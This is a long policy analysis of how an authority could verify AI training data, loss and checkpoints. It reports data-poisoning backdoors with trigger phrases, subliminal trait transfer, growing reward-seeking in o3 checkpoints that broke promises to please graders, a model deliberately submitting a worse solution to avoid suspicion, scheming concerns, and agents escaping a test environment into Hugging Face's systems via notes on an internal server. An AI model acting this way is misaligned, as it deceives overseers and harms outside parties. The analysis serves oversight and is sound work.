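A crawler, the program that collects web pages, keeps a log of each address it visited, when it visited and what the site sent back. Websites also log their visitors, so an inspector can ask a few large sites whether the crawler came on the days in the developer's log. For licensed data, the inspector can compare the developer's licences and invoices with the publishers' copies. Public collections are easier still to check. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes dated snapshots of billions of web pages, and an inspector who knows which snapshot a developer used can download the same one.

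The developer then runs filtering code over the raw data to remove duplicates, junk and anything else it has decided to exclude. An inspector can run the same code on a sample of the raw data and compare the result with the final data set. That would expose a filter that the developer described but never applied. The inspector could also plant documents that the filter should remove and check whether it removes them. Both tests require the developer to keep the raw data, which takes up much more space than the filtered version.

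A data manifest combines these records. It lists every document or file in the final data set with its source, licence, collection date, the filters it passed through and its hash, the short fingerprint used in commitments.

Records of this kind can establish facts about rights, but they can't answer legal questions. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Web archives keep old copies of many of these files, so an inspector can find out whether a site objected on the day of the crawl. It is for the courts to decide whether the developer could lawfully train on the page anyway, and a licensing authority would be wise to leave that question to them.

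The developer's own staff write most of the manifest, and they could write it after the training run. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype platform that generates the manifest instead. A developer uploads its data, starting model and settings to the platform, which someone else runs. The platform trains the model, hashes every input and output, and signs the resulting list. In the researchers' tests, it reliably detected files altered afterwards and added almost nothing to the training time.

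Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, because such code could falsify the record. The platform handles only small classification and prediction tasks, so no frontier developer could use it as it stands. An authority could still copy the practice of hashing and signing inputs automatically. A signature proves that a file has not changed since the platform received it, but a data set with false source labels would also get a valid signature.

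### Sampling documents from a hash tree

An inspector may want to check documents from the data set without taking a copy of it, and without letting the developer choose which ones to show. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this possible:

1. The developer hashes every document and puts the hashes in a fixed order.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
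3. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root.
4. Before training starts, it gives the inspector the root and the number of documents.
5. Later, the inspector picks a position at random, say document 613,204,118. The developer hands over that document and the one neighbouring hash needed at each level of the tree.
6. The inspector hashes the document, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and carries on to the top. If the answer matches the root, the document was in that position when the developer made its commitment.

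A tree for a billion documents has 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes a hash, the proof for one document takes 960 bytes. The developer could not later replace even one document without changing the root.

With a tree, the inspector learns only about the documents in the sample. The developer could instead hand over the complete list of hashes, which would take only 32 gigabytes. But developers treat their sources as trade secrets, and anyone who held the list could hash a known web page and see whether the developer had used it.

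The inspector can then compare each sampled document with its entry in the manifest. If the inspector can recognise a false entry, the odds of finding one are the same as for repeated segments.

A variation on the tree can prove that a particular file is absent. The developer sorts the hashes by value instead of by training order and shows the inspector the two adjacent hashes that the missing file's hash would fall between. This works if the developer sorts the hashes honestly, but only for exact copies. Changing a comma gives the file a new hash, so the method could not support a claim as broad as "no instructions for making nerve agents", which a program would have to check by reading the documents.

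### What Europe and California make developers publish

No law yet requires developers to give an authority a manifest or a hash tree. The closest requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of the training content no later than the day the model goes on the market. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027.

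The form covers all stages of training, but it is far less detailed than a manifest. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top band, including those for xAI's Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a model with only 3 billion parameters. The developer must name each public data set that supplies more than 3 per cent of its public data of that type (text, images and so on), and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. For licensed data, it need only disclose that it has licences and which types of media they cover. It doesn't have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

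The form requires developers to describe in general terms the measures they took to exclude illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Scientific papers on how a virus adapts to mammals are legal, so a developer can complete the form without mentioning whether it removed them.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of the form in practice. OpenAI ticks the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. It names one public data set, Common Crawl, without identifying the snapshots. In the space for web domains, it gives categories, including "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". OpenAI added a third box, "Other", to the form's "yes" and "no" boxes for whether it has commercial licences with rights holders. Its answer on synthetic data is more useful because it names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources,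 though it does not identify the specialised internal and third-party models it also mentions.

Other large developers have had mixed results. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries by early December and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+, Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family a B and a C+. Pleias, a small French developer, earned top marks for both, so the form can be filled in well. When enforcement began in August, the lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled.

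The AI Office can fine a developer for a bad summary, and it sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Commission officials will examine whether the developer completed the form properly, which is much easier than checking whether the answers are true. The Commission has said that it will not check whether specific content went into a model.

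California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026. Its main duty, in *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve things a developer must describe, including the sources or owners of its data sets, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The developer has to provide only a "high-level summary", and Conventus Law points out that the law does not define this phrase.

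OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and names no data set. It also puts the start of data collection at about 2018, whereas the European summary for GPT-6 Astra dates the crawled data back to about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. One date may refer to the age of the web pages and the other to when the company gathered them. An inspector could resolve this by asking OpenAI, which members of the public have no way to do.

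In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston says that Anthropic's Californian disclosure is longer but not much more informative. The disclosure refers to "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. It also omits the pirated book collections that litigation against the company had already exposed. Johnston also criticises the law for requiring developers to disclose the date they first used each data set but not whether it contains information on biological weapons.

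xAI is trying to have the law struck down. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that the company regards the summaries as compelled speech and argues that even a partial list of sources could help its rivals. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law while the case continues, though MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win. An appeal court heard the matter on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later. An authority that examined manifests in confidence would avoid much of this dispute, since rivals would learn nothing.

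Developers would have to get used to giving regulators direct access to their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, gave OpenAI one point out of 20 on data, for identifying its crawler and explaining how websites can block it. The company scored zero on whether any independent organisation had direct access to the training data.

### What the finished model reveals

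An inspector who doubts the records might test the model itself. A membership inference test estimates whether a model was trained on a given document, usually from how well the model predicts the document's text. Accurate predictions may mean that the model was trained on the document, but they may also mean that the text is easy to predict or that it quotes other documents in the training data. Most of the work in designing a test is distinguishing these cases.

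Researchers commonly rate tests of whether a document was in the training data by a figure called AUC. This is the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen training document as more likely to have been in the data than a randomly chosen document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Some early tests on language models scored above 0.7, but the comparison made them look better than they were. One popular benchmark compared old Wikipedia articles, which were in the models' training data, with articles on events from 2023, which were too recent to be. A test could therefore do well just by telling old text from new. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that simple programs that never used the model could beat the published tests on such benchmarks.

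Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used the open Pythia models, whose developers had kept part of the original data collection out of training. Five tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters barely did better than guessing in most settings. The researchers give two reasons. A language model is usually trained on each document only about once, among a vast number of others, so a single document leaves little trace. Also, so much text repeats across the web that a document outside the training data often shares long passages with documents inside it.

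The tests might have been too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility with a method that requires much more computation. The method trains many extra models, some with the document and some without, to learn what difference the document makes. On models of up to 1 billion parameters, it did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. For many individual documents, the answer could also change if the researchers retrained the target model with different random choices.

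An AUC of 0.7 is of little use for enforcement. Suppose an inspector tests 10,000 documents that a developer says it excluded from training, but the developer used 100 of them. The inspector sets the test to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the documents that were not used. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the test will flag about 99 documents that the developer excluded and about 6 of the 100 that it used. No authority could revoke a licence on that evidence, and a document that the test did not flag might still be one of the 94 used documents it missed.

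Some related methods give firmer answers to narrower questions. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many documents to decide whether a model had trained on a whole collection. Their method gave correct answers on parts of the Pythia data, with no false positives. To use this method, an inspector needs a second collection of the same kind that the developer certainly did not use, such as an author's unpublished drafts, and such collections are hard to find.

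If a model can recite a long and distinctive passage, it has almost certainly trained on a copy. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost in full, but had not memorised most of the books tested. A model's failure to recite a text is therefore not evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

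Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary tests cannot provide such proof, because nobody can work out how often they give false positives. They recommend planting canaries, random strings that appear nowhere else. The owner of a collection generates 1,000 such strings, inserts one and withholds the rest. If a model was not trained on the inserted string, there is only a one in a thousand chance that it will rank that string as the most predictable. Laboratories that hold dangerous biological data could put canaries in their files now with almost no effort. However, a developer that noticed the canaries could remove them, and a string that appears only once may affect the model too little to be detected.

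### 250 documents in a billion

Sampling and membership tests both work better on large amounts of data than on small ones, but small amounts can matter too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute. Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. The researchers tried to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish whenever it met a certain trigger phrase. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and random words.

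The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at all four sizes, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers had reason to expect that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made larger models harder to attack.

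If 250 such documents lie among a billion, a random sample of 1 million contains a quarter of a planted document on average. The chance of its containing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

For a 95 per cent chance of finding a planted document, the inspector would need to draw about 12 million documents and recognise a planted one on sight. Even working perfectly, the hash tree would prove only that each sampled document is genuine, which has no bearing on documents outside the sample.

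Alternatively, a program could check all the data. A small classifier with 100 million parameters could process the 20 trillion tokens of the earlier example in about 4 × 10²¹ operations, about 0.02 per cent of the compute used in the training run. The developer could run the classifier on its own machines under supervision, so the data would not have to leave the building.

If the classifier reads all of a billion documents and wrongly flags one in 10,000, a person or another program has to check 100,000 false alarms. It also finds only what its designers taught it to look for. Random words after a trigger phrase are easy to spot once one knows about them, but an attacker with a more serious purpose could write fluent documents that look like any other web page. The study did not show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour or a much larger model. Even so, an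 authority should not treat a clean scan as proof that nobody has tampered with the data.

### Data written by other models

Harmful material can be harder for an inspector to recognise in model-generated data than in text from the web. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything else from its output and trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl about 12 per cent of the time, while the copy trained on the numbers chose it about 60 per cent of the time.

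The same thing happened with a worse trait. The researchers took numbers from a model they had trained to behave badly and discarded those with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the rest sometimes gave violent or otherwise alarming answers to innocent questions. Neither human readers nor AI classifiers could find the trait in the data.

The effect appeared when the two models had started from the same or nearly the same weights, and mostly disappeared when they had not. A mathematical result in the paper suggests why. If two models share their starting weights, a small step of training one on the other's outputs makes it more like the other overall, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers therefore carry information that only a model with the same or nearly the same starting weights can pick up.

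For an inspector, the history of synthetic data matters more than its content. A manifest should record which checkpoint generated each batch and which weights that checkpoint descended from, so that an authority that later finds a fault in one model can trace the others that learned from it. The European form requires only the names of general-purpose models already on the market and, for any other model, some information such as a general description of its training data, if the developer knows it and rights holders may need it. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model. If that means it started from fresh weights, the experiments give less reason to worry about text from GPT-5.6. The risk is greater in post-training, where developers often train a model on answers from an earlier version of itself.

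A developer can also distill a competitor's model by training on its outputs. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

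An accusation that a developer trained its model on another company's chatbot answers is hard to settle by examining the model. Chatbot answers are all over the web, so a model may imitate ChatGPT, or even call itself ChatGPT, because the developer's crawler collected some of them by accident. The company that runs the original chatbot has better evidence, since it can see which accounts sent millions of systematic questions. It would still need to connect those accounts to the developer and show that the answers were used in training.

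A watermark could supply that last link. Some models generate text with a slight bias in word choice that readers do not notice but a program with the right key can detect. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of this bias. The traces were detectable with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false positive, even when only 5 per cent of the training text carried the watermark. As with canaries, someone has to add the watermark before training.

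A domestic licensing authority can take the simpler step of demanding the developer's bills for access to other companies' models and comparing them with the developer's manifest. American regulators could not require a company in Hangzhou to hand over its bills.

### Whether leaving material out works

An authority would have little reason to check exclusions if models learned the dangerous material anyway. The best evidence that filtering helps comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, which a classifier then judged. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

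On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing, while their other abilities showed no decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood far more of this training than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

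Anthropic had a more modest result when it filtered out information about a wider range of weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports that filtering cut a model's advantage over guessing on harmful questions by about a third, without a noticeable loss in harmless subjects. The two experiments used different filters, models and tests, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret. It does suggest that an authority should specify how well a filter must perform, since either filter would satisfy a licence that required only "filtering".

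The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the question, as a search tool might. Frontier models are also many times larger, and may be able to work out from ordinary biology some of what a filter removed. Baker and colleagues argue that even a perfectly verified technical rule needs a separate analysis of whether it reduces the risk. A condition on data would therefore also require tests of what the model can do.

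A filter on pretraining data also doesn't screen the data used in later stages. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 128 H100s could perform in roughly four minutes. The filtered models withstood that much training, but a developer with a collection of dangerous papers could train for a hundred times as long in seven hours. The manifest therefore has to cover fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. When a stage is this short, an inspector can have all of its data read.

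## Inspecting checkpoints and loss during the run

Even an authority that knows exactly how much compute and which data went into a run may not know what kind of model the run is producing. To find out before training ends, inspectors have to examine the unfinished model and the records of how it is changing. If a licence requires a developer to get permission to continue past a stated point, the authority needs this evidence to decide whether to grant it.

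### What developers already record

A developer already has the loss curve and a series of checkpoints from pretraining, and it tests some of those checkpoints during the run. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says in its proposal *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that developers investigate their runs mainly to fix problems with a model's abilities and usability.

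Reinforcement learning also gives inspectors the tasks, the graders and the scored attempts to examine. The 5 trillion tokens of attempts in the earlier example would fill only about 20 terabytes, no more space than 50 checkpoints of the same model. Nobody could read them all, so inspectors would need AI monitors to pick out the attempts a person should read.

Records of restarts are less complete, because a job scheduler logs that a run went back to an older checkpoint but not why. If engineers notice that a model is cheating its grader, they might return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the grader, or carry on and add training examples of good behaviour. Apollo Research wants developers to document each such decision and what prompted it. Any one response may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may have selected a model whose misbehaviour is merely harder to see. This danger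 is greatest when engineers respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on reasoning that looks better. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this is too much.

Developers also keep incident logs, including security alerts, outages and reports from their monitors. Different teams may hold these logs without realising they are looking at the same problem, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

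### Pretraining loss as a licence limit

The loss curve is the easiest of these records to turn into a rule, because it gives a single number for an unfinished model. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it would be 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

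In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and argued that developers should use loss in shared safety standards. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The commitments would be voluntary, but an authority could write the same limits into a licence.

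Pachocki sees modern AI as mostly a way to harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large amount of data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists his practical reasons for using loss. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, takes longer to reach a ceiling than ordinary tests do, and can be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which would help an authority that wanted to approve pretraining and reinforcement learning separately.

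OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of its own code, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

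OpenAI's unreleased November model has already reached 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. A legislature that wanted to set a limit at 0.70 would have until about February 2027 to do so.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. It falls from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for the strongest model the company now uses internally. These figures are far below OpenAI's only because each company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

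Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it does not register what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 reports the losses of several models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss (company's own scale) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
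| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A licence that forbade OpenAI to train a model to a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in its main models came from later stages of training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that frontier AI laws assume greater ability comes from more pretraining, while companies were turning to other methods.

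A cap on loss could still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how capability scores rose across 19 open-weight reasoning models when loss stayed the same. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that ratio held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent of the original pace. Ivanov doubts that the ratio would hold exactly, especially once a cap left developers with no other way to improve their models. Pachocki's measure does better here than the table suggests, but halving the average rate of improvement does little for a licensing authority that wants to stop a particular dangerous model.

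### Measuring loss when a developer wants it high

Even honest developers can get different average losses from equally good models, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give a page the same probability, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. An authority could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

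The results also depend on the choice of text. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve is a product of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. Recent models also train more heavily on code, so a test on code might make them look better than they are. Ivanov measured the open models on code, web pages and miscellaneous material, and his main result hardly changed. An authority could test a checkpoint on its own unpublished texts, which would take little compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 20 minutes on eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

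Deliberate distortion would be harder to deal with, because a cap gives developers a reason to make their models look worse. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights at the end of training, which lowers the loss. A developer could change how it does this, add a second training objective, or replace next-token prediction with another method. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks such choices could raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose nothing. But it would have to make its product worse or lie about the results to lower its capability score.

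In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. An inspector might expose tricks like this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint on ordinary text. If the loss dropped steeply after a few steps, the developer would have to explain why. Nobody seems to have tested this check on a regulated developer, and it would not catch every such trick.

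Kaplan also objects that developers could respond to a cap on pretraining by applying much more reinforcement learning to a smaller model, or by slipping ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after the measurement. Lorica adds that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan thinks heavy reinforcement learning is the riskier route. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing the task.

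Kaplan's evidence is an automated audit of four models that Anthropic post-trained in the same batch. The score for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. A comparison of four models from one company can't show whether stronger pretraining makes models safer.

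Models with lower loss may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that they can do more without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan accepts both findings but replies that the models doing the monitoring will improve as well.

He would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements taken after post-training: an index of overall capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved humans remain. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for capabilities research. Most of these measurements are harder to make than measuring loss, and a capability index is available only once the model has the capabilities. An authority could therefore use a low loss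 as a reason to inspect earlier, and use other evidence to decide whether training may continue.

### Levels of access to a checkpoint

How much an inspector can learn from a checkpoint depends on the access the developer allows. An inspector can question the model through a simple interface, but other tests require access to its internal workings. Each further level of access usually adds a security risk.

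| Access | Question it helps to answer | Added security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through an interface | How does the model answer ordinary requests and test questions? | Outsiders learn what an unreleased model can do and could train another model on its answers |
| A version without safeguards | What could the model do if its refusals and filters failed? | Anyone who stole the login could get dangerous help |
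| Raw reasoning text | Did the model cheat, or discuss its grader, on the way to the answer? | In bulk, the text is valuable for distillation |
| Permission to fine-tune | Does the model have hidden skills, and how easily could someone retrain it for harm? | The inspector may create a more dangerous model than the developer's |
| Internal activations | Do the model's internal calculations suggest something it does not write? | They reveal the design and, in bulk, could help someone reconstruct the weights |
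| The weights themselves | Is this the declared model, and do the results hold on independent machines? | A thief could take the whole model and run it without limits |

Developers add many safeguards late, so a checkpoint from pretraining may answer dangerous questions that the finished product would refuse. Those safeguards can also hide what the underlying model tends to do. In one test, OpenAI found that its models were more than a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software.

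Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Researchers can train a small program to recognise patterns in them, such as one that appears when the model identifies its input as a likely test. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need this kind of access because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) likewise argues that evaluators should examine more than a model's inputs and outputs, with safeguards when they work remotely.

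Activations are hard to export in bulk because they take up so much space. A model with 100 layers, each passing on 12,000 two-byte numbers per token, would produce 2.4 gigabytes of activations from a thousand-token conversation. It makes more sense to analyse them on the developer's machines and send out only the results. Limiting how much data those machines can send out would also help protect the weights. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 400 days to copy the example model's 400 gigabytes of weights.

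Apollo Research recommends this sort of limit for anything valuable only in bulk, including raw reasoning text. The limit does not protect secrets that fit into a sentence, such as an improvement to the training algorithm. Once an inspector learns such a secret, the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle their clients' secrets on similar terms.

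Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too, partly to keep their test questions secret from developers. This matters more during a run than after it, because a developer that sees the questions at a checkpoint still has weeks to train on them. The easiest arrangement to start with is for the developer to run the inspector's tests itself, but then it has to see the questions.

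For most purposes, inspectors could use a guarded machine at the developer's site instead of taking the weights away. If they could fine-tune a checkpoint and read its activations there, they could run nearly all the same tests. They would still have to trust that machine or install their own.

### What earlier checkpoints add

Inspectors who test only the final model may find a bad tendency without learning where it came from. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

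The study was designed to measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants, and in those cases a model pursuing the task behaves the same way as a model pursuing the score.

To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used training instead of instructions because a model might treat an odd claim in an instruction as false or as a sign of a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

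| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 trials, so chance could explain a shift of five or six points in the early figures, but not the much larger growth in the difference. The late checkpoint was extremely honest when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so an inspector who tested it only under that belief would have been reassured.

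The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents gave users and developers conflicting preferences and left out the grader. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed any document more quickly.

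Reading the model's reasoning would have caught only part of this. In separate tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but acted to please it in 39 to 42 per cent. To repeat the main experiment, an inspector would need at least two checkpoints and permission to fine-tune.

The study is limited as evidence about released models because OpenAI adds safety training to those, the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and o3 is no longer a frontier model. But o3 is not the only model with this tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because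 a perfect score might look suspicious.

A series of checkpoints also helps an inspector find what caused a tendency in the model. If the tendency appears once and persists, the inspector can halve the range with each test, so six tests are enough to find which of 64 intervals between checkpoints it appeared in. The developer then has to disclose only the tasks, attempts and rewards from that interval. Apollo Research suggests starting with such narrow slices, or with old runs whose secrets have lost their value. If the cause is a single broken grader, it would be fairly easy to repair. A slight pressure across hundreds of tasks would be much harder to remove, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to conclude that the cause is a broken grader.

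Some tendencies may become undetectable before the run ends. Apollo is most concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developer. It argues that a final test would miss a scheming model that was careful about when to misbehave and whose reasoning had become impossible to follow. At an earlier checkpoint, the model might be less careful or its reasoning might still be readable. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen, and it has an interest in the argument because it plans to carry out such assessments itself. The o3 study shows a tendency growing during a run but does not show one becoming undetectable.

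An inspector also has to know that the series of checkpoints is complete. A developer could hand over genuine checkpoints from one branch of the run and leave out another branch that caused concern. If the developer had to send the authority a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, along with the hash of the previous checkpoint, it could not change the recorded sequence later. The inspector could compare the number of hashes with the scheduler's record of jobs, and re-run a few segments of training to confirm that one checkpoint led to the next.

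### OpenAI's warning signs

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs that began two months earlier, so the incident is a useful case for judging what an inspector could have seen.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that required files from the internet, which the agent could not access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages, failed, and left a file there. On 12 May, another agent used the server to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May they had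 a working message board and a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time.

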